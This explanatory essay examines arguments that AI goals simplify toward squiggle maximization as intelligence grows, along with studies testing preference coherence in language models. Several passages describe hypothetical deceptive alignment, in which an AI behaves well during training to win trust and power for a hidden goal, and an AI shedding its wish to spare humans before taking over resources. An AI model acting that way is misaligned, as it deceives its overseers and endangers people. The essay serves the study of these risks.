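An AI with millions of unrelated preferences might have at least one that favours human survival, but it could lose that preference if it shed most of them as it became smarter and more consistent. In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument that something like this could happen, and that the AI could end up close to a squiggle maximizer. If the argument works, the paperclip maximizer describes what a complicated agent turns into after enough improvement, and is not just a convenient teaching example.

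Ngo presents the argument as the version of Yudkowsky's reasoning that he wishes he had known a few years earlier. He doesn't say that he endorses it or claim that Yudkowsky would.

### The argument from compression

The first premise is that more intelligent minds compress their representations, the internal descriptions they use to think about the world. Ngo takes intelligence to be roughly the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognizes a cat in a photograph can remember "a cat on a sofa" and a few details instead of the colour of every pixel. Scientists do the same with larger amounts of data. The formula d = 4.9t² (with distance in metres and time in seconds) reproduces nearly all of a table of 10,000 measurements of falling stones, and also applies to stones that nobody has dropped yet.

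The next premise is that goals are representations too. An AI has to represent what it wants, and Ngo doubts that there is a clear line between goals and beliefs. Wanting to run a marathon is a lot like believing, deep down, that running one would be good. So whatever compresses an AI's beliefs would probably compress its goals as well.

Coherence gives him another reason to expect this. An agent with many conflicting goals that it can't easily reconcile will struggle to act consistently. If it pursues its goals hard, it will also keep meeting cases that they don't clearly cover. It could decide each case separately, but its list of rulings would keep growing, whereas a few unifying principles might settle them all. Moral philosophers face the same choice when a strange thought experiment causes trouble for a theory. Some add an exception, and others accept a strange conclusion to keep the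 theory simple.

The last premise is that the simplest goals resemble squiggle maximization. Ngo calls this part vague and speculative, but he expects the simplest goals to have two features:

- **They are decomposable.** The agent can score small pieces of the world separately and add up the scores, without considering how the pieces affect each other. The function that led to tiling, U = v(region 1) + v(region 2) + ..., has this form. Nobody could measure the freedom or justice in a cubic nanometre, so a goal that scores very small regions will be about something like the shape of a molecule.
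- **They are broad in scope.** "As many squiggles as possible in this room" sounds modest, but the agent has to know what counts as a room and whether the doorway belongs to it. "Everywhere I could ever reach" leaves fewer cases to decide.

Ngo first wrote about unbounded goals, but changed this to broad goals after the mathematician Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions violate some requirements of rationality. For example, a gamble with a one-half chance of 2 units of utility, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8 and so on has infinite expected utility, which is incompatible with the Continuity axiom. An agent that is coherent about gambles like this can't value every additional squiggle as much as the last.

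If the three premises are true, and the compression never stops, an AI will come to want the universe full of some small pattern. Training might not prevent this, even though developers would hardly reward an AI for making squiggles. An AI with almost any far-reaching goal might realize that behaving well now will earn it more trust and power later. It would then behave equally well whether it ultimately wanted squiggles or human welfare, so its training scores would not favour either goal. Any general pressure toward simple representations would favour squiggles, so the AI could become steadily more dangerous without any change in its behaviour.

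Ngo compares this process to utilitarianism. Most people care about honesty, dignity and kindness for their own sake, but utilitarians come to treat them as rough guides to a single aim, welfare. Some utilitarians define welfare as a list of goods, which preserves much of what they originally valued. Others define it as people getting what they want, and others as pleasure alone. A few of this last group would like to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. If scientists found the smallest brain circuit capable of pleasure, these utilitarians would want to make as many copies of it as possible, which would make them a kind of squiggle maximizer.

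Ngo is somewhat worried that more intelligent people seem more sympathetic to this view. This is weak evidence, as several commenters told him. Few philosophers want hedonium, and those who say they do may still raise families and listen to complicated music. Humans also vary too little in intelligence for us to infer from them what a superintelligence would value.

Ngo told a commenter that his argument works equally well for an AI with many goals, because he is trying to explain why *any* of them would be about squiggles. But the pressure toward simplicity he describes might also reduce the number of goals. One kind of squiggle takes fewer bits to specify than sixteen kinds, so an AI with the simplest possible goal would pursue only one kind.

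Yudkowsky commented that nothing important depends on the squiggles being small or simple. He guessed there was a one in four chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would value tiny squiggles above all, but he had never considered the question before and thought the guess might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. He also said it wouldn't shock him if an AI's goals ended up far more complicated than ours, since training might create preferences faster than evolution did, and some might survive the AI's later reflection. So he does not seem to think an AI's goals must become simpler as it becomes smarter.

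### How old values become special cases

In *Value systematization*, Ngo had already described how complicated values could give way to simple ones. He defines value systematization as learning to represent one's previous values as examples or special cases of "other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

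One of his examples is a person who strongly values honesty for its own sake. She thinks about why honesty matters, becomes a utilitarian, and concludes that it matters only because it usually makes people better off. She then starts lying whenever it is useful. Her new value explains most of her old one, but she now does things her earlier self would have hated.

An AI might do the same. If training leaves it with curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources, it might come to see all three as ways of gaining power over the world. The result could also be benign, as when an AI that values obedience and human morality combines them into the goal of doing what people would have wanted in an ideal situation.

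Systematization makes values simpler, but the original values may already have been coherent. Suppose an AI treats each lie as equivalent to a loss of 5 units of welfare, so it lies only when doing so would raise welfare by more than 5. After systematization it cares only about welfare, and it would lie for a gain of 1. The two versions differ only in how much they value honesty. Both give a definite answer in every case, and neither can be money-pumped.

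A commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about a simpler W instead. The commenter thought the agent might use W as a quick approximation, but would keep checking that W still served X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that values like honesty aren't already quantified. Before systematization, there may be no answer to whether a particular statement counts as a lie, or to what the agent should do when two of its rules conflict. An agent that keeps its old values has to tolerate these gaps.

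He is right that the gaps are real and that a capable agent would want to fill them, but it could do so without replacing its values. Another commenter suggested that a mind could record that one rule takes priority over the other in a given situation. Chess experts seem to learn this way, refining their rules and adding exceptions. Courts often do the same, as when a judge who decides whether borrowing a neighbour's car without asking is theft makes the law of theft more definite without replacing it with a law about welfare. Each decision of this kind makes the agent's values more coherent but also makes their description longer.

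Ngo accepts that agents also want to preserve their existing values, which he calls conservatism. In *Value systematization*, he gives this as a reason to doubt that AIs will become squiggle maximizers, because an AI that began with values related to its training tasks would find squiggles alien and undesirable. He expects early general AIs to be more conservative than humans, because a large neural network has less need to save space than a brain does. He also doubts that the simplest values would be about tiny things. A superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "maximizing power" might be about as simple for it as any molecular pattern, and "maximizing human flourishing" might be nearly as simple.

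The same essay describes how an AI could lose a value altogether. Suppose it has ten values and systematizes nine of them into one. The tenth then accounts for much of the remaining complexity, so training that favours simplicity might remove it. If that value was a slight wish to spare humans, we would be worse off than if the AI had left all ten alone. But the wish would disappear because it added complexity, not because it made the AI incoherent.

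People's values can also become more coherent and simpler at the same time. *Value Capture*, an article in a philosophy journal, describes people who adopt an institution's metrics as their own values. For example, a student who once wanted to understand history might come to want only high marks. The article says that our values then become "clear, coherent, and shared", which is part of the attraction. They also become narrower, because institutions need metrics that are easy to measure and record at scale. The values therefore become simpler because of what institutions can record, rather than because they are more coherent.

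### The same goal in fewer bits

A goal can take fewer bits to state without changing. One critic of Ngo's argument imagines a simple AI that has to choose a number from 1 to 10 and wants it to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once the AI learns the concept of an even number, it can store its goal more briefly as "choose an even number", but the same numbers still satisfy the goal.

The new wording would matter if the AI could choose from a larger range, such as the numbers from 1 to 20. An AI with the original list would reject 12, while one with the concept would accept it. Compression can therefore change what an agent does in new situations, even if it changes nothing in familiar ones. An AI with new powers would face many new situations.

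Ngo replies to the critic that some goals have no faithful translation. Someone who believes the Earth is flat might want to reach its edge. If she learns that it is round, she could keep that exact goal only by imagining a whole false world in which the edge exists. She is more likely to adopt a goal that is simple in her new picture of the world, such as going to one of the poles or into space. AIXI-atomic had the same problem with carbon, and it chose the imaginary world.

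Ngo thinks this happens in milder cases too. People once thought air was a basic substance, but it is a mixture of gases, mostly nitrogen and oxygen. An agent that wanted air might struggle to decide which mixtures count, and come to want gas in general instead. This seems much less likely. People who loved sea air did not come to love all gases when they learned that air is a mixture. They accepted that "air" has vague boundaries, which rarely caused them any trouble. So changes in an agent's picture of the world can push it toward simpler goals, but mainly when its old goal no longer makes sense.

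Lossless compression also has a limit. Suppose the goal of the machine that weighs ten things against each other can't be described in fewer than 300 bits. Any shorter goal must then lead to a different choice in some situation. To get down to the 50 bits of the paperclip machine's goal, the machine would have to give up things it values far more than the memory it would save, which is about enough for 31 characters of text.

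Some commenters made a related objection to the first premise. They said that finding patterns is part of intelligence, but that a mind with plenty of memory gains nothing from compressing its knowledge so far that it becomes harder to use. Ngo largely accepted this in a follow-up. In theory, one could deduce all of chemistry from the basic laws of physics, but remembering the chemistry is much faster. He imagined a park ranger who knows a huge number of facts about animals and then learns the theory of evolution. She doesn't forget the facts, because she still needs them. The theory organizes them and helps her predict what unfamiliar animals will do.

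He therefore stopped claiming that intelligence makes representations simpler and claimed instead that it makes them more *systematic*, meaning that a few basic principles organize the rest. He still thought this would push final goals toward simplicity. But the ranger presumably goes on liking otters after she learns why they exist, so an agent's representations might become more systematic without its final goals becoming simpler. He also conceded that an AI would try to protect its existing goals, even if doing so made it somewhat less intelligent, and that this objection does not weaken as the AI becomes more intelligent.

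More intelligent minds also represent more things. A person has an idea of calculus, while a mouse has none that could be made more compact. A dog seems to want more complicated things than a single-celled organism, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. An agent's goals as a whole could become more complicated even if each goal became more compact. These examples come from evolution and human life, so they may not apply to AI, but Ngo's example of utilitarians has the same limitation.

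The last premise is also questionable, because a goal need not be about small physical patterns. One commenter suggested that an AI might care about how abstract algorithms behave or about the properties of mathematical structures. Such an AI would want computers rather than squiggles, and would care about their physical form only for efficiency. Another pointed out that an AI's inputs and outputs are data, so a goal about how matter is arranged throughout the universe may not be simple for it. If the simplest goal could be of either kind, we can infer little from the argument about what the AI would want, though an AI that covered the Earth in computers would be no safer for us than one that covered it in squiggles.

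### How conflicting drives settle

The commenter who imagined an AI discovering heavy and light water described three ways in which its conflicting drives might settle:

| Outcome | Is it coherent? | What the AI still wants |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps undoing its own work as it switches between the two | No | Both |
| It decides that only heavy water counts | Yes | Heavy water |
| It puts 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light | Yes | Both |

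The commenter also imagined an AI in which one drive makes heavy water on Mondays and Tuesdays and another makes light water on the other five days. Each drive would like to take over the other's days. Suppose the AI can make 10 tonnes a day, but each drive spends 40% of its time sabotaging the other. In a week, the AI makes 12 tonnes of heavy water and 30 of light. Without the sabotage, it would make 20 and 50, which is better for both drives.

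The drives could agree to stop, but each would have to trust the other, so they might do better to merge into one agent that wants both. Let h and l be the tonnes of heavy and light water, and suppose that the new agent's utility function is

U = 2 ln h + 5 ln l

where ln is the natural logarithm, which gives both kinds of water diminishing returns. Utility rises at a rate of 2/h for heavy water and 5/l for light. With 70 tonnes to divide, these rates are equal when h is 20 and l is 50, so the agent makes exactly what the drives would have made without sabotage. If its output doubled, it would make 40 and 100. Weights of 9 and 1 would produce the 90% to 10% split. The merged agent is coherent and has one utility function, but it still has both of the original goals.

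The merger also depends on the shape of the utility function. With U = 2h + 5l, the agent would make only light water, so the heavy-water drive would have no reason to agree.

Because a fight destroys something, there is always a division that both drives would prefer to fighting, as long as they agree about who would probably win. Suppose both expect that the heavy-water drive would have a 20% chance of winning, and that damage from the fight would leave the winner with only 60 tonnes a week. If each drive values every tonne of its own water equally, fighting is worth 12 tonnes to the heavy-water drive and 48 to the light-water drive, so the division of 20 and 50 is better for both.

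If the drives disagree about their chances of winning, there may be no division that both would accept. A heavy-water drive that thought it had a 90% chance of winning would demand at least 54 tonnes, and the light-water drive would still want at least 48, but there are only 70 to share. A deal could also fail because one drive controls the AI's planning and could break its promises later. In either case, one drive may defeat the other, and the AI would become coherent by losing a goal. *Value systematization* raises a similar possibility, that negotiations among an AI's motives could leave some of them with almost no power. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't determine which of these outcomes will occur.

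An AI might also delete a weak drive that is outweighed in every decision, since removing it would save a little effort without changing what the AI does. This could be bad for us if the drive were a slight wish to spare humans. The wish might be outweighed while the Earth was nearly all the AI had, and be deleted before the AI had so much that sparing us would take only a billionth of its resources. But an AI that planned ahead would see that the wish would matter later, and would have reason to keep it.

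Drives may not need to merge. The LessWrong post *distributed vs centralized agents* describes citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together to remove him. They could appoint a leader, or they could rely on what the post calls procedural values. If each of them values honesty, for example, they can all learn more easily how widespread the hatred is. They can cooperate in this way even if their ultimate goals differ. If the parts of a mind could do the same, the mind might act consistently without a central goal. This arrangement would probably be less reliable than a merger when the parts disagreed about something important.

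### What training makes simple

Neural networks have a well-known bias toward simple functions, meaning simple rules for turning inputs into outputs. This differs from a bias toward simple goals, though the two are easy to confuse. A large network contains billions of adjustable numbers, and many settings of them produce the same behaviour. Simple functions seem to correspond to more of these settings than complicated ones do, so gradient descent is more likely to find them. This may explain why networks often do well on new examples instead of just memorizing the ones they were trained on.

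A simple function can serve two goals. A machine could divide its output between heavy and light water by following this rule:

*If there is less than nine times as much heavy water as light, make heavy water. Otherwise, make light water.*

A few lines of code could implement this function. A robot that uses cameras and motors to make paperclips needs a far more complicated function, because it must recognize objects, predict the results of its movements and make plans. Its goal takes one word to state but is a tiny part of that function. A machine that follows the rule "always make heavy water" has a simpler function than either, and may have no goal.

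Extra goals may also add very little to the complexity of an agent that can already plan. Suppose that a planner takes a million bits to describe, apart from its goals (the figure is invented, and surely too low). The total is 1,000,050 bits with one 50-bit goal and 1,000,300 bits with ten goals that take 300 bits together, which is 0.025% more. A bias toward simplicity might still favour the one-goal version if both fit the training data equally well. But if the data contained enough choices in which the other nine goals made a difference, the one-goal version would get those choices wrong. Ngo notes that a simpler goal can even make the whole function more complicated, because an AI that cares only about welfare may need elaborate strategies to work out how to promote it.

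The bias matters most when different goals fit the training data equally well. Ngo's deceptive AI, which behaves well only to gain trust, fits the data as well as an AI that wants to behave well. If squiggles are easier to represent than human welfare, the bias favours the deceptive AI. But the deceptive AI also has to keep working out that good behaviour will lead to more squiggles later, a step that an AI that simply wants to help can skip. *Value systematization* suggests that training might therefore replace a hidden goal that rarely affects behaviour with the ordinary human values the AI was imitating. We don't know which effect would be stronger in a very capable system.

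Another LessWrong discussion concerned an essay that compared training to a test which countless strange shapes could pass, and suggested that we should therefore expect training to produce something strange. A critic objected that training does not choose at random among everything that passes, and that anyone who predicts disaster has to explain why the *simplest* function would be harmful. A defender replied that a function could look weird to us and still be simple, and that nobody knows how to choose data that would rule out harmful functions.

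The critic was right about how training works, and the defender was right that simplicity doesn't guarantee safety, but neither point makes a single goal more likely. The simplest function that fits a huge collection of human writing still has to reproduce the variety of that writing, whose authors wanted many different things. The critic did not think this would protect us forever, because once AIs train other AIs on data they produce too quickly for people to check, nobody will be able to judge what a model is like by looking at its data.

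### From coherence to ethics

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that seeking coherence could make an AI's goals *less* like a paperclip maximizer's. He uses "coherence" in a broader sense than satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, to mean making a whole set of beliefs and desires support each other while treating all of them as open to revision.

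He begins by observing that even "maximize paperclips" is too vague to program. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that could never hold paper because all the paper has been made into paperclips. Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance but not all, so the AI would have to learn the rest of its goal.

This leads to a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. To learn a goal, an agent needs a standard for judging whether it has the right one. But if it has such a standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. He answers that the standard can be coherence itself, which is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal.

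He then argues that coherence must extend over time. Hortense, an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, doesn't care now about pain she will feel on any future Tuesday, although she minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Because she knows she will be horrified on the day, she has to hire thugs to drag her there. She looks more like two agents in conflict, much like Alice and the werewolf, than like one agent with odd tastes.

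For an AI, the boundary between itself and others would be even less clear. It could copy itself, exchange memories with other programs and build its own replacements, so there may be no fact about which later system is really "it". Petersen says that a continuing line of goals, which he calls a teleological thread, matters instead. The AI sees its successors as part of its thread, so it should see its predecessors, including the people who designed it, the same way. Those people wanted paperclips for holding paper, so on this argument the AI will make useful ones and leave us some paper.

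Petersen argues that even if the designers were evil, their goals are connected to other people's goals in the same way, so the AI has no clear place to stop. It will end up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, and he thinks this search is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The step from successors to predecessors looks weakest. An agent has a good reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then promote what it wants. But it has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals, since doing so would usually promote something else. Children often know what their parents hoped they would become and decide to become something different, and this doesn't make them incoherent.

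Petersen also relies heavily on the lack of sharp lines between agents. But agents can still differ greatly, just as noon differs from midnight even though no sharp line separates day from night. A coherent AI could care fully about its exact copies, less about altered ones, and not at all about us. Even if it took everyone's goals into account, it would have to decide how much weight to give each. Coherence would not stop it from giving its own goal nearly all the weight, just as a w of one trillionth was coherent.

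Petersen concedes some of this. He doubts that coherence is enough to make an agent ethical, and cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. He hopes that coherence combined with facts about copying and identity will be enough. He gives the whole argument about a 30% chance of being right, because it depends on several claims all being true. His summary lists six, and if they were independent, each would need a probability of about 82% for the argument to reach 30%.

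Petersen's argument also doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is so simple that there is nothing to learn about it. Programmers might specify an exact alloy, shape and size for a paperclip and tell the machine to make as many as possible. Petersen says that we would then "still be in serious trouble". The same is true of a squiggle maximizer, because its goal would already specify an exact pattern. If Ngo were right that AIs converge on such goals, Petersen's route to ethics would work only for an AI that was still uncertain about its goal.

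## What do tests of current AI systems show about coherence and the number of goals?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are quite consistent when they choose between pairs of described outcomes. They are less consistent when the format of the question changes, and when they fail at long tasks, they often fail in a different way each time. None of the main studies measures how many goals the models have, although both sides in the debate about AI risk cite them as if they did.

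### Kayaks, poverty and asteroids

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could describe the choices of more than 20 models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, some personal, such as receiving a kayak, and others about the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty, a devastating asteroid strike, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in most experiments, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

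Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them, mainly pairs that looked close and outcomes they had not yet compared often. They then assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². On that assumption, the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

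where Φ is 0.5 when the two means are equal and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead. Suppose that less poverty has a mean of 1.2, a kayak has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference of 0.8 is divided by √1, and Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should choose less poverty 79% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the answers, and the researchers check them against answers they left out. If a model's preferences go round in circles, no set of means will match them well.

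The match improved steadily with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer. Random answers would produce them in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they satisfy completeness and transitivity. This definition leaves out the axioms about gambles, but they tested gambles separately, with offers such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. More capable models gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of the possible results. This is better evidence of coherence in the full sense, which includes the axioms about gambles, than a complete and transitive ranking alone.

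Their evidence on Completeness is weaker. They count a model as more complete if it chooses more decisively, but the axiom allows indifference.

### Coherent about how many things?

The method gives each outcome its own utility, so it doesn't assume that a model has only one goal. The outcomes include money, animals, government policies, human lives and the treatment of AIs. If the result is sound, the obvious interpretation is that these models weigh many things against each other fairly consistently, like the agent that divides its resources between paperclips and gardens.

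Mazeika and colleagues also estimated the rates at which models trade one good for another. They fitted a curve to each good,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity. Utility then rises as much between 10 and 20 units as between 1,000 and 2,000. For many goods this curve fitted GPT-4o's choices very closely, so its utilities showed diminishing returns, unlike the paperclip maximizer's.

A paperclip maximizer could still do well on the main test. It would rank $500,000 above $10, because more money buys more paperclips, and it would rank the asteroid strike near the bottom. Its ranking of all 500 outcomes could be perfectly consistent, and we couldn't tell from the fitted utilities that it valued every outcome only as a means to making paperclips. Mazeika and colleagues found signs that models value some outcomes as means. In 20 short scenarios, larger models assigned higher utility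 to situations that were likely to lead to good results, and this pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

Showing that a model has several final goals would require ruling out any single quantity that explains its whole ranking of outcomes. The study gives some evidence against two candidates, power and the spread of similar AIs. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, but the larger ones tended to rank coercive power low. Their preferences also matched only moderately well with how much an outcome would spread AIs like themselves. It is hard to think of another single quantity that would explain their views on kayaks, carbon taxes and sick children, so it seems much more likely that they have several goals.

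The fitted utilities predict models' choices less accurately when the question is open-ended. One question asked which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. On questions like this, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but it leaves many choices unexplained.

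Mazeika and colleagues also distinguish coherence from stability. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, although the researchers say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes. They also retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%, so training changed its preferences but only modestly reduced how closely its answers followed them.

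### When the question changes

In GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the rankings stayed largely the same despite translation into six other languages, typing errors, new labels for the options, and long stretches of unrelated software logs. But other researchers found that models' expressed values could change a lot for no good reason.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.114 is the standard deviation between people in different countries. In a second experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters written in different cultural styles.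 Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it chose significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

They also re-examined the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries.

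A model can coherently be indifferent between countries. If it has to choose anyway, it might break ties by habit, always picking the same country. But that habit can't explain an exchange rate of ten to one. If a life counts the same in every country and more lives are better, ten American lives must be better than one Japanese life, which means there is no tie to break. So either the neutral answers don't show how GPT-4o chooses, or the exchange rate doesn't show what it values.

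Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated the first possibility, that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright. Khan and colleagues think the answers are largely responses to the format of the question. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they didn't exactly repeat the original test, and they accept that models may be consistent in narrower circumstances. Even so, if an agent's ranking depends on whether the question offers a neutral option, the agent isn't simply ranking outcomes, and a utility function fitted to its answers in one format may describe the format as much as the agent.

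Newer models are just as consistent when forced to choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. But each fit covered only one subject, which was religions, animals, countries or policies. A model could rank animals and policies consistently within each subject without having a settled way to weigh an animal against a policy. The mixed list of 500 outcomes is a better test of whether an agent can balance different goals.

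The 2026 paper's title also reports a "utility-behavior gap". According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found no reliable effect when they tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them. The same review of earlier work describes a study that found only moderate internal coherence in what models choose, as opposed to what they say they prefer. In another study, models professed nearly identical values but often behaved differently from how they described themselves. A system that said it valued paperclips but made something else would be far less worrying than the paperclip maximizer in the thought experiment.

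Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used a more demanding test, which checks amounts as well as rankings. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay $40 for a kettle and $25 for a lamp. It should then estimate that the person would need $15 to accept the lamp in place of the kettle. If its estimate is $22, no single utility function fits all three answers. Ford and colleagues conclude that one utility function can't faithfully summarize the models' judgments. But these judgments were about what some person wants, and a model could have consistent goals of its own while being bad at estimating someone else's.

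*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises treating tests of this kind as diagnostics, not as evidence that a model has a stable utility function. It also describes how training might produce some of the consistency. Developers commonly train a model with a reward model, a second system that has learned from people's comparisons between answers and scores the model's answers. Because the reward model gives each answer a single score, its preferences can't be circular. The trained model may pick up some of this consistency, which could then reflect the training method more than intelligence. Some newer methods don't rule out circular preferences, but the survey found no study that had run the standard economic tests on models trained that way.

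### Who is a hot mess?

A second line of research suggests that intelligence makes agents *less* coherent. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess", and supported the idea with a survey of 15 people. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, describes how the survey worked.

Four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 in all. Five others ranked the whole list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This was true within each of three groups: living creatures, AI models and organizations.

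The question about coherence had three parts: how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as trying to "optimize a single fixed utility function", how well the behaviour fitted a "coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein meant these as three ways of asking one thing, but they can have different answers. The word "fixed" adds a requirement of stability, as it did in the definition of strong coherence. Someone who has never studied decision theory would probably take "single" to mean one aim, but a "set of goals" can include several.

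A woman who divides her week sensibly between her job, her children and a choir might do badly on the first part and well on the other two. If a rater puts her below a beetle, we can't tell whether the rater thinks she is inconsistent or just has more interests. People also know far more about each other's hesitations than about a beetle's, which may make the beetle look more single-minded than it is. The survey had 11 raters and no observations of behaviour, so it is best treated as a record of impressions.

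### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

The 2026 paper replaces impressions with a calculation. Hägele and colleagues put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divide its average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

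Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose that a question has four possible answers and A is correct. In the version of the measure that uses squared differences, a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. Four models might score as follows:

| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
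| All four equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last model is by far the best and has by far the highest error-incoherence. When a model is nearly always right, its few mistakes are exceptions to its usual behaviour, so they count as variance. For a single pass-or-fail software test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 27 of 30 attempts scores 0.9 and one that passes 3 scores 0.1. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher score. Most of their results use logarithms instead of squares, but they report similar patterns with both.

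The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about matters such as being shut down. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when the researchers split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer group, though accuracy was similar. In one example, which they chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

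On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence, as expected, and giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced it in most cases.

In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target before they could reach it reliably. The variance came from different starting points, since the networks' outputs involved no randomness. A system can therefore have a single, very simple goal and still fail mostly through inconsistency.

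Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve.

### What the critics objected to

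The LessWrong writer RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, complained that the paper's technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting, and that its publicity switches between that definition and the word's ordinary meaning. The complaint has some force. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues (2026) contrast failures due to incoherence with "systematic misalignment". But a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a mistaken belief about chemistry, and needn't have a goal that its developers would dislike. Bias on such a test doesn't measure misalignment, so a fall in the share of error due to bias doesn't show that misaligned goals are becoming less likely.

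The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence", where the revised paper often uses "error-incoherence". The newer term is clearer, though the revised paper still uses "more incoherent" to describe how models change.

A commenter on RobertM's post found the whole premise ridiculous, because AI companies are eager to build models that stay coherent over longer and longer tasks. But models can improve in this way while variance makes up a larger share of their error. For example, if a model's error falls from 100 to 30, with bias² falling from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, the model is much more reliable, but the share of error due to variance has risen from 40% to 67%. Another commenter suspected that people on LessWrong also confuse two notions of coherence.

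*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. The main experiment groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and Hägele and colleagues agree that this also tends to group them by difficulty. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question partly addresses this problem. But an attempt may run long because the model has already gone wrong and is still searching for an answer, in which case the length is a result of the failure rather than its cause. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the paper's measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

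### Which agents could these measures tell apart?

The agents from earlier examples make it easier to see what the two calculations measure. Suppose that each agent makes its choices repeatedly, and that the tester wanted it to do something else:

| Agent | Fitted utilities | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the option with the most paperclips | Good fit | 0 |
| Always puts 20 units into paperclips and 80 into gardens | Good fit | 0 |
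| Always trades red for green, green for blue, and blue for red | Poor fit | 0 |
| Is indifferent between two options and tosses a coin | Good fit, with equal utilities | Above 0 |

Error-incoherence measures whether an agent's errors repeat, but an agent can repeat itself without being coherent. The consistent two-goal agent and the one that trades in circles can't be distinguished by this measure, because each does the same thing every time. Only the coin-tosser scores worse, even though it violates no axiom.

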